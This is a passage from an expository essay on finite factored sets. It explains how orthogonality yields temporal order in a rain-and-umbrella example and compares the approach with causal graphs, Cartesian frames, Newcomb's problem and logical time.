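X and Y are dependent. If they were independent, rain and umbrella would occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052, but the table gives 0.18. A causal arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause could explain this dependence, so Pearl's method does not infer an order between X and Y.

The talk also suggests asking whether X is independent of whether X and Y differ. They differ with probability 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.1. The probability that it rains and they differ is 0.02, which equals 0.2 × 0.1, so X is independent of whether they differ. Y is not, because the probability that Y = 1 and they differ is 0.08, whereas independence would require 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.026.

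Garrabrant uses the first result to infer that X is before Y. This conclusion has to hold for every factored set that could underlie the data, including those with more detail than we can observe, so he defines a model of W as a factored set (S, B) with a function f from S to W. The slides for the talk *Finite Factored Sets* describe W as a set of observably distinct worlds. Different worlds in S may map to the same world in W. In the keys example, twelve worlds in S correspond to only eight observable combinations of rain, umbrella and keys. Each variable on W is also a variable on S, because f maps every world in S to a world in W, where the variable has a value.

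Take any model in which X and Z are orthogonal and Z is not certain. Write H_X, H_Y and H_Z for the histories of the three variables. The proof has four steps:

1. H_X and H_Z have no factor in common, and H_Z is not empty.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H_X is in H_Y or H_Z. None is in H_Z, so H_X ⊆ H_Y.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so every factor in H_Z is in H_X or H_Y, and by step 2 it is in H_Y.
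4. H_Y therefore contains the factors in H_Z, which H_X lacks, so X is strictly before Y.

The same argument with X and Z exchanged shows that Z is also strictly before Y.

Models also help with the meteor story, whose five worlds have only a trivial factorisation. S can have three yes-or-no factors (meteor, rain and umbrella), and f can map all four combinations with a meteor to the same world.

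### Where the third variable comes from

A researcher who uses causal graphs can reply that she would reach the same order if she were given Z. Suppose she lists all three variables and assumes no hidden common causes. X and Z are independent, but each is dependent on Y, and they become dependent on each other once we know Y. Y is therefore a collider, and the graph is X → Y ← Z.

If she allows for hidden causes, she can conclude from the data only that Y does not influence X. A hidden variable V might influence both X and Y. But if V accounts for the whole connection between them, X is independent of Y and Z given V. Since Y and Z together determine X, V must determine X too, so from Garrabrant's point of view X is just a coarser version of V.

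She can also infer the order without listing Z, if she assumes that one variable is a function of the other plus independent noise. If we add the values 0 and 1 so that 1 + 1 = 0, then Y = X + Z, and the noise Z is independent of X. In the other direction, X = Y + Z, but Z is not independent of Y, because Z = 1 on 31% of days with an umbrella and only 3% of days without one, so only the direction from X to Y fits the assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier discovery method that relies on independence between functions of two binary variables, and note that it does not extend to larger cases.

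The two sides therefore agree on what follows from Z but disagree about who supplies it. A researcher with a causal graph has to think of Z or assume a form for the noise. In a factored set, Z is one of the fifteen partitions, so nobody has to propose it. According to the talk, Pearl's method can infer some orders that factored sets cannot, but only because it assumes more about how the world divides into variables.

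The inference also requires the person to make mistakes at exactly the same rate on rainy and sunny days, here 10%. If she forgot her umbrella on only 5% of rainy days, X and Z would be dependent, and the argument would not apply. The same table could also arise if the umbrella came before the rain. Suppose that something first gives her an umbrella with probability 0.26, and then makes it rain with probability 0.18/0.26 if she has one and 0.02/0.74 if she has none. Garrabrant's method excludes this case because almost any small change to one of these three probabilities would make X and Z dependent, whereas in the original story they are independent whatever the probabilities of rain and mistakes are.

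This is a reason to prefer the original story, but not proof of it. The argument assumes that the probabilities of the factors are set separately, and that nothing adjusts them to each other. Researchers who assume faithfulness take a similar risk, but usually with variables they already have reasons to regard as causes.

### Primitive and derived concepts

Garrabrant also interprets the result as being about concepts, using an example that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could describe it by its number and colour, or by whether it is "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). Number and colour are independent, so by the argument above both come before whether the symbol is grue or bleen. Garrabrant suggests that coming first in this sense is part of what makes a concept good to think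 with.

The set of four umbrella worlds alone gave no reason to treat any of the variables rain, umbrella and match as more primitive than the others. With the probabilities added, rain and match are primitive and umbrella is derived. This is surprising, because an umbrella is a more familiar thing than a match between umbrella and weather. But it makes sense if match stands for the person's mistakes, which are a separate source of randomness. If people instead took umbrellas without looking at the weather, umbrella and rain would be independent and match would be derived. Which concepts are primitive therefore depends on how the worlds came about, and a concept can be useful in everyday life without being primitive.

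### A longer chain

Garrabrant's second example adds a variable that depends on Y, and the keys fit it exactly. The data now contain the following facts:

- rain and match are independent
- given umbrella, keys are independent of rain and of match
- without that condition, keys depend on rain, as before, and also on match: she drops them on 16% of days with a match and 34% of days with a mismatch
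- umbrella does not determine keys

Garrabrant proves that in every model with these properties, rain is strictly before umbrella and umbrella is strictly before keys, so we can recover the whole order from a distribution over eight worlds.

A graph with just rain, umbrella and keys would leave the directions of both arrows open. Adding match creates another problem, because rain and match together determine umbrella. Once we know rain and match, umbrella gives no further information about keys, so an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would delete the link between umbrella and keys. The researcher can avoid this by first using match to direct the arrow from rain to umbrella, then replacing match with keys. Since rain and keys are independent given umbrella, umbrella is not a collider, so the second arrow must point from umbrella to keys. But she has to know which variables to remove and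 when, which is unnecessary with factored sets.

### Changing a derived variable

A causal graph lets us work out what happens if we set a variable from outside. In a factored set, we can start from one world and copy the values of some factors from another. This works well for factors such as rain or match. But if a world has no umbrella and we ask what it would be like with one, we could either change the weather or reverse the person's mistake, and the factored set doesn't determine which.

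Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if knowing its value is the same as knowing the values of all the factors in its history. Rain is counterfactable, but umbrella is not. Total cholesterol is not counterfactable either if HDL and LDL are factors, which is the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines found.

He also defines a weaker notion for when we care only about some variable V. X is counterfactable relative to V if, given X, the factors in its history are orthogonal to V. For example, total cholesterol is counterfactable relative to heart disease if the risk depends only on the total, because the way we change the total then doesn't matter. So we can use a factored set to show when an intervention on a coarse variable is well defined. For an intervention on umbrella, however, a causal graph is more definite, because it specifies that the intervention doesn't change the weather.

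### Factored space models

In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues, including Sam Eisenstat, restated the theory in terms that statisticians are more likely to know. They start with a product of finite sets, which they call a factored space, instead of a set with a list of partitions. Variables are functions on this product, and the factors become independent background variables, like those in Pearl's structural models. They call conditional orthogonality "structural independence".

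A factored space model of some observed data consists of a factored space and a function from it to the possible observations. Some distribution on the space with independent factors must produce the observed probabilities through this function. For rain and umbrella, the space {rain, sun} × {match, mismatch} gives such a model, with the probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 from the example.

Their main theorem has the same content as the fundamental theorem. They also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space with the same independences, so the theorem that d-separation is sound and complete follows as a special case. Their main theorem is more general because it also applies to variables that are not nodes of the graph, such as the sum of two nodes.

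This makes factored spaces at least as expressive as causal graphs for describing independence. But that alone doesn't solve the problem of finding the right factors, because every distribution has a trivial model with one factor, whose values are the observations themselves. In this model, all non-constant variables have the same history, so none of them is strictly before another. To learn an order, we still have to require that the model represents the independences in the data.

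### Limits of the theory

If one model fits the data, infinitely many do, because we can always add a factor that f doesn't depend on. Garrabrant therefore looks only for conclusions that hold in all of them. These conclusions can be strong, as in the example, but we may learn the order of two variables without learning how many factors there are or what they mean.

Checking every model is impossible, and in 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide if a given order follows from a set of independences. A proof that only models up to a certain size need checking would provide such an algorithm, but it might be too slow to use. A set of sixteen worlds has 181,880,899,201 factorisations, and the model behind the data may be larger than the observed set. The number of partitions, which are the possible variables, grows from 15 for four worlds to 4,140 for eight. Someone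 who tests so many variables on limited data will find some that look independent by chance.

He told Filan that the method makes most sense for a trial we can repeat very many times. A person cannot collect such data about most events in her life.

Special probabilities can also make the method fail. Suppose it rains on exactly half of all days, and the person still makes mistakes on 10% of days. Her mistakes are then independent of the weather and also of whether she has an umbrella. By the argument above, rain would be strictly before umbrella and umbrella would be strictly before rain, which is impossible, so no factored set can represent all the independences in these data.

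Garrabrant regards a probability of one half as a coincidence that his theory, like Pearl's, sets aside. But someone who is completely uncertain between two possibilities will often give each a probability of one half. In the interview he sketched a possible solution, in which a factored set also comes with symmetries, such as a rule that two factors may be swapped. He had only a fragment of it at the time.

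The theory also needs finite sets. Suppose the worlds are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each place. We can answer the question "are there finitely many 1s?" from any tail of the sequence, however late it begins. But no place belongs to all of these tails, so there is no smallest set of factors that answers it, and the question has no history. The fundamental theorem also fails. The questions "is it all 0s?" and "is it all 1s?" both depend on every place. Yet in every distribution where the places are independent, at least one of these two sequences has probability zero, so the questions are independent too. Garrabrant conjectured that the theorem still holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values. The 2024 paper also assumes finite sets.

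Garrabrant suggests, only as an idea for future work, that a researcher might learn something about the factors even from data without any notable independences. A distribution over n independent yes-or-no factors has n free parameters, while an arbitrary distribution over W has one fewer than the number of worlds. If W has more than n + 1 worlds, most distributions over W could not have come from n such factors.

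### How factored sets relate to Cartesian frames

A model with two factors is nearly the same as a Cartesian frame over W. One factor gives the agent's options and the other the environment's, and f sends each pair of options to a world. According to Garrabrant, the only difference is that the model does not specify which factor is the agent.

The umbrella worlds had two such frames, one in which the person decides whether to take the umbrella and one in which she decides whether it will match the weather. The probabilities in the example support the second, since its rows and columns are the factors match and rain. Data can therefore help us choose a frame, which was not possible in the theory of frames. But the data do not show that the person rather than the weather is the agent.

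Factors can also represent teams. In the footballer example, there is one factor each for the player, the teammates and everything else, and the team is the first two factors together. A commitment removes values from a factor instead of dividing the agent into several factors, so we need a second factored set to describe the agent after the commitment.

Observation has a counterpart too. Let A be a variable that represents the agent's choice, and let V be a variable that contains everything the agent cares about. A observes an event E relative to V if two conditions hold:

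- A is orthogonal to whether E happens
- given that E does not happen, A is orthogonal to V

In other words, the agent cannot affect whether E happens, and its choice affects nothing it cares about if E does not happen, so it can safely choose as if E were true. To observe a variable with several values, the agent must be divisible into parts, one for each value, and each part must have no effect on V when the variable takes a different value. For the person at the window, one part decides what to do in the rain and the other what to do in the sun. This resembles Garrabrant's preferred definition of observability for frames, in which a team has one member for S and one for its complement.

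He applies the two conditions to puzzles about agents whose choices others can predict. In one, a predictor puts money in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to respond to the full box in a certain way. The agent sees the money but does not observe it in this sense, because its choice affects whether the money is there. In another, a predictor tosses a coin. On one result it asks the agent for a payment, and on the other it rewards an agent who would have paid. The agent cannot affect the coin, but whether it would pay on one result affects what it receives on the other, so the second condition fails.

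Garrabrant says that factored sets capture many of the benefits of frames and also give a meaningful notion of time, which frames mostly fail to do. With frames, the modeller had to supply a sequence of partitions to put Yosef's choices in order. In a factored set, the histories provide an order once we have the factors, and we can sometimes learn about the factors from probabilities.

Frames still have an agent, so we can ask what it can guarantee, prevent or respond to. With a factored set, someone must first decide which variable represents an agent. To infer from data that rain comes before umbrella, we also need to know how often the person takes her umbrella in each kind of weather. A frame doesn't require these frequencies.

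## Working with several incompatible factorisations

A factored set has a single list of factors, but Garrabrant has also considered using several lists. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he hopes to derive the variables from the possible worlds, and adds that we may instead want to reason with "multiple incompatible factorizations" at once. He doesn't define "incompatible", so the definition below is only one reading, based on the factors and histories of his later theory.

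### When factorisations are incompatible

The set of four umbrella worlds has four factorisations: {umbrella, rain}, {rain, match}, {umbrella, match} and {which world?}. We can't merge the first three, because umbrella, rain and match together do not factorise the set.

Different factorisations do not always conflict. Suppose the worlds also differ in whether the person drops her keys, so that there are eight worlds. We can factorise this set into keys and a four-valued variable for umbrella and rain together, or into umbrella and a four-valued variable for rain and keys together. Both factorisations group the same three independent variables, so a modeller can accept both by accepting those three variables.

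This suggests calling several factorisations of W compatible if there is a factored set S, with a function from S onto W, in which no two variables from the same factorisation have histories that share a factor. Otherwise they are incompatible. S may contain more detail than W. The frames for the footballer and for his team are compatible if every combination of choices leads to a different world, because both frames group the same three choices.

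The factorisations {umbrella, rain} and {rain, match} are incompatible. To prove this, suppose some S supports both.

1. The history of rain then shares no factor with the history of umbrella or with the history of match.
2. Umbrella and rain together determine match, so every factor in the history of match is in the history of umbrella or of rain. None is in the history of rain, so they are all in the history of umbrella.
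3. Rain and match together determine umbrella, so by the same reasoning every factor in the history of umbrella is in the history of match. The two histories are therefore equal.
4. Umbrella and match together determine rain, so every factor in the history of rain is in this shared history. But rain has no factor in common with it, so the history of rain is empty.

A variable with an empty history has the same value everywhere, but W contains both rain and sun. So no such S exists, however much detail we add. Exchanging the variables gives the same result for the other two pairs. The factorisation {which world?} is compatible with each of the others because it has only one variable.

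Most factorisations of larger sets conflict too. A factorisation of eight worlds into three yes-or-no variables is compatible with only four of the other 1,680 factorisations: the three that group two of its variables together, and the trivial factorisation. Probabilities do not always help us choose between conflicting factorisations. If the four umbrella worlds are equally likely, any two of umbrella, rain and match are independent, so the data give us no reason to prefer any of the three factorisations.

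### What to hold fixed

Suppose the person has her umbrella and it is raining, so the world is ur. What the world would be like if her umbrella did not match the weather depends on which factorisation we choose. With {rain, match}, we hold the rain fixed, so she has no umbrella and it rains. With {umbrella, match}, we hold the umbrella fixed, so she has her umbrella and the sun shines.

The same is true of the other two variables. Starting from ur, we get:

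| Variable we change | Variable we hold fixed | New world |
|---|---|---|
| match | rain | nr |
| match | umbrella | us |
| umbrella | rain | nr |
| umbrella | match | ns |
| rain | umbrella | us |
| rain | match | ns |

So without her umbrella, the person would have got wet if we hold the rain fixed, but not if we hold the match fixed. Holding the rain fixed is useful if a thief takes the umbrella as she leaves the house, because the rain continues and she gets wet. Holding the match fixed is useful to a friend in a windowless room who knows that she always checks the weather. He can reason that if she had left her umbrella at home, the sun would have been shining.

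### A frame for each factorisation

Each factorisation into two variables gives a 2×2 frame once we decide which variable belongs to the agent. If the person chooses umbrella and the environment chooses rain, we get the frame for the room without a window, with the rows ur, us and nr, ns. If she chooses match instead, the rows are ur, ns and nr, us. In the third frame, she chooses umbrella and the environment chooses match:

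| | match | mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | ns | nr |

The duals of these frames give three more, in which the person takes the environment's position. In the umbrella–match frame, the weather depends on what she does. Its "mismatch" column is the pessimist's column p, in which it rains exactly when she leaves her umbrella at home.

The person at the window has four rows, two from the umbrella–rain frame and two from the match–rain frame. If she commits to the two policies that ignore the weather, always carrying the umbrella or always leaving it, she has the umbrella–rain frame, as she would in the room without a window. Committing to the two policies that depend on the weather gives her the match–rain frame.

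The two factorisations are still incompatible. Her frame has three independent factors: the weather, what she would do in rain, and what she would do in sun. Umbrella and match each depend on all three, so neither is orthogonal to rain. Umbrella becomes orthogonal to rain only under the first commitment, and match only under the other. So one frame can contain incompatible factorisations as alternatives, each of which applies once the agent has given up some of her options.

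We cannot add the umbrella–match frame in the same way. The policy of taking the umbrella exactly when it rains rules out a mismatch, so no world fits the cell in that policy's row and the "mismatch" column.

### Newcomb's problem

The choice of what to hold fixed has practical consequences in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

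There are four worlds, since the agent takes one box or both and the closed box is full or empty. They have the same structure as the umbrella worlds, and the counterpart of match is whether the prediction is correct. If we treat the action and the contents of the box as the two variables, the payoffs are:

| | box full | box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **take one** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

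The agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whichever column is true. If we treat the action and the correctness of the prediction as the variables, the same four worlds give:

| | prediction correct | prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **take one** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **take both** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither row is better in both columns. If the predictor is correct with probability p whatever the agent does, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when p is above 0.5005. So each of the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem follows from one of these factorisations.

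Statistics may favour one of the factorisations. Suppose 30% of agents take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about agents who take one box and equally often about those who take both. The action is then independent of whether the prediction is correct. The inference that put rain before umbrella now puts the action strictly before the contents of the box, even though the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Someone who favours taking both boxes can reply that the early factor is the agent's disposition, which shaped both the prediction and the action, and that nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

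### An agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010 the philosopher Gary Drescher proposed a version of the problem, known as agent-simulates-predictor, in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. He distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, but the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. After the simulation, the agent knows whether the box is full and no longer regards this as depending on its choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can work this out without simulating the agent, so it leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent too weak to run the simulation might have received $1 million.

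*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post, gives a formal version and credits it to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent and the predictor are programs that search for proofs, one in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the other in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves about these programs is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on down to $0. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

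Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC, with a limit on the length of its proofs, and the predictor uses PA without a limit. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does:

- If PA proves that it takes one box, then it does, because ZFC can prove that PA is sound.
- If it does take one box, PA can prove this by listing the steps of the program, because the program always stops.

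Taking one box therefore leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box and the predictor fills it.

If the agent and the predictor exchange axioms, the agent searches all proofs in PA, and the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can work through it and prove what the box contains. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

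A commenter on the post points out that the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the predictor's are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. He still finds it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box leads to nothing but cannot prove that it leads to a million. Others have questioned whether the problem is fair. For example, if the game repeats and the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, an agent that also learns can discover that taking one box gets the box filled.

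In a footnote to his introduction, Garrabrant writes that problems like this one make him think the world has no single "true" set of variables. He does not justify the claim there, but the two tables for Newcomb's problem suggest a justification. An agent that has simulated the predictor holds the contents of the box fixed and varies its action. Someone comparing different agents from outside instead holds the accuracy of the prediction fixed and sees the contents vary with the action. No finer list of independent factors supports both descriptions.

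I don't think this is enough to establish the claim, because the agent may simply have chosen the wrong variables. The case for keeping both descriptions is stronger if the agent also needs to treat the box as an ordinary physical object, for example to work out whether it can lift the box.

### Earlier in logical time

In a comment below his last post on frames, Garrabrant describes the problem in terms of which facts should count as inputs. He imagines receiving a proof that he will take a certain action, and then having to choose. His choice determines whether he receives that proof. The proof must also compress his deliberation, because otherwise he could not take it in. He concludes that some details of the proof are not "true inputs" for him. He would like to say that deciding what to do on seeing a proof comes before the proof in "logical time".

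Abram Demski explains this term in *Logical Time*. A chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines the game that would follow, sees that she would lose and chooses a different move. The imagined game never takes place, but her real move depends on it, so she is logically later than the imagined game. Demski offers the notion as an aid to intuition and warns readers not to take it too seriously.

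In one toy model, a program proves theorems in order of proof length, and the logical time of a fact is the moment when the program proves it. A predictor with stronger axioms may find a short proof of what an agent will do, even though the agent thinks for much longer. The agent then places the prediction earlier than its own choice and concludes that it cannot influence it. But agents that act as if they control the predictor could do better. The agent is later in the sense that it can use longer proofs, while the predictor is later in the sense that it has stronger axioms.

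Demski suggests reducing these factorisations to one with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. It eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An agent and a predictor can still forecast each other well by studying how similar agents behave in similar situations. But a predictor that does not run the agent's whole computation could always be wrong, so the agent's actual decision adds a little information, which Demski thinks breaks the loop.

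Garrabrant develops a related idea in MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021). In Newcomb's problem, we want to say the decision comes before the box is filled, although a physicist tracking every atom would say it comes after. One response is to allow several kinds of "before", one for agents and one for physics. He thinks this is right but not sufficient, because some loops seem to be a real part of the situation. His example is two programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so in a sense each one's cooperation causes the other's.

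His proposed solution is to let a coarse description of something come at a different time from the detailed version:

| Situation | Earlier | Between | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary choice | a rough model of the consequences | the action | the actual consequences |
| Newcomb's problem | a rough model of the action | filling the box | the action in full detail |
| two programs that read each other's code | an abstract proof that they cooperate | – | the detailed run of each program |

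In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent's overall decision could then come before the proof, while the exact steps of its deliberation come after it. In Cartesian frames, what an agent can observe already depends on the level of detail, as in the prime-number example, so an agent might be able to respond to a proof's conclusion but not to every line of it.

Factored sets partly fit this proposal, because a coarser version of a variable is never later than the detailed one. An event such as the filling of the box can come between them if its history contains all the factors in the coarse action's history and only some of those in the detailed action's history. The theory permits this order but does not guarantee it.

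### No rule for choosing a frame

Frames let a modeller put incompatible factorisations side by side, but they don't help her choose between them. Morphisms run from weaker agents to stronger ones. No two of the three 2×2 umbrella frames have a morphism between them in either direction, so none of the three agents is stronger than another in this sense. The umbrella–rain and match–rain frames each have a morphism to the frame of the person at the window, because her frame has all their rows and the same columns. The umbrella–match frame has no morphism to hers, because the weather in its columns changes with her choice.

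In Newcomb's problem, even what the agent can observe depends on the frame. If we add the two conditional policies to the action–contents frame, as we did for the person at the window, the agent can observe whether the box is full. In the action–correctness frame, each column contains one world with a full box and one with an empty box, so the agent can never observe the contents, even after a perfect simulation of the predictor. This matches Garrabrant's view that the proof is not a true input. But the modeller gets this result only if she has already decided that the contents depend on the action, which is the question the agent needed to answer.

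Combining the frames is no easier. The modeller could weight the frames and average their recommendations, but she would have to justify the weights, and frames contain no probabilities from which to derive them.

### Logical uncertainty

The set W is itself a problem when the uncertainty concerns a computation. In Slepnev's version, the agent and the predictor are fixed programs. When the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, logic alone determines that the agent takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. The other three worlds in the table are contradictory, but neither program has ruled them all out when it starts searching.

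If W contains only logically possible worlds, it cannot represent logical time. Each question about a fixed computation then has the same answer in every world, so the question is the trivial partition and its history is empty. The computation's rough outcome and its detailed steps both have empty histories, so neither comes strictly before the other. To get the order Garrabrant wants, we have to include impossible worlds.

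If a modeller includes every world that the agent has not yet refuted, a factorisation of that set may stop working as the agent rules out more worlds. Suppose the agent proves that the predictor never fills the box for an agent that takes both. Three of the four worlds remain, and three is prime, so action and contents no longer factorise the set, and neither does any other pair of variables. In the frame, the cell for "take both" and "box full" would be empty, but the definition of a frame requires a world in every cell.

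Garrabrant regards logical uncertainty as a major open problem for frames. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, he lists unravelling causal loops and deriving logical causality from logical induction among the applications he hopes for. Ordering the facts within a computation therefore remains a research goal.

### When linked causal graphs are enough

Someone using causal graphs may prefer to keep a separate graph for each description and link the graphs by causal abstraction. This is enough when one description is a coarser version of the other, corresponding interventions have corresponding effects, and each question can be answered using just one of the graphs. For example, a graph with the variable "is it raining?" can explain why the person takes her umbrella, and a graph with the exact rainfall can explain why the gutters overflow.

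The umbrella–rain and match–rain descriptions contain the same information, so neither is coarser. We can translate between them, but setting a variable in one may correspond to following a policy in the other. To make the umbrella match the weather without changing the weather, the person must take it when it rains and leave it at home when it's sunny. A modeller who allows interventions that respond to other variables can include such policies, and then two linked graphs can represent the same choices as the frame of the person at the window.

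The difficulty is greater when a coarse description is one of the causes. In the MIRI post, Garrabrant notes that an arrow from a detailed variable to its coarse version runs in the opposite direction from all his examples. If we placed the coarse version first instead, we could add a second copy of it, computed from the detailed variable, and then exchange the two copies. In a factored set, the two copies are the same partition, so there is only one variable to place.

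A graph can represent the Agent Simulates Predictor problem without a loop if we treat the agent's program as a variable. The program influences the prediction, and both influence the action. This graph is enough for an engineer choosing which program to install, because it shows her that a program that always takes one box receives the million. An agent that is already running can consider setting its action alone, which leaves the prediction unchanged, or it can reason as if it were setting its program, which also changes the prediction. The graph contains both interventions but does not determine which one represents the agent's choice.
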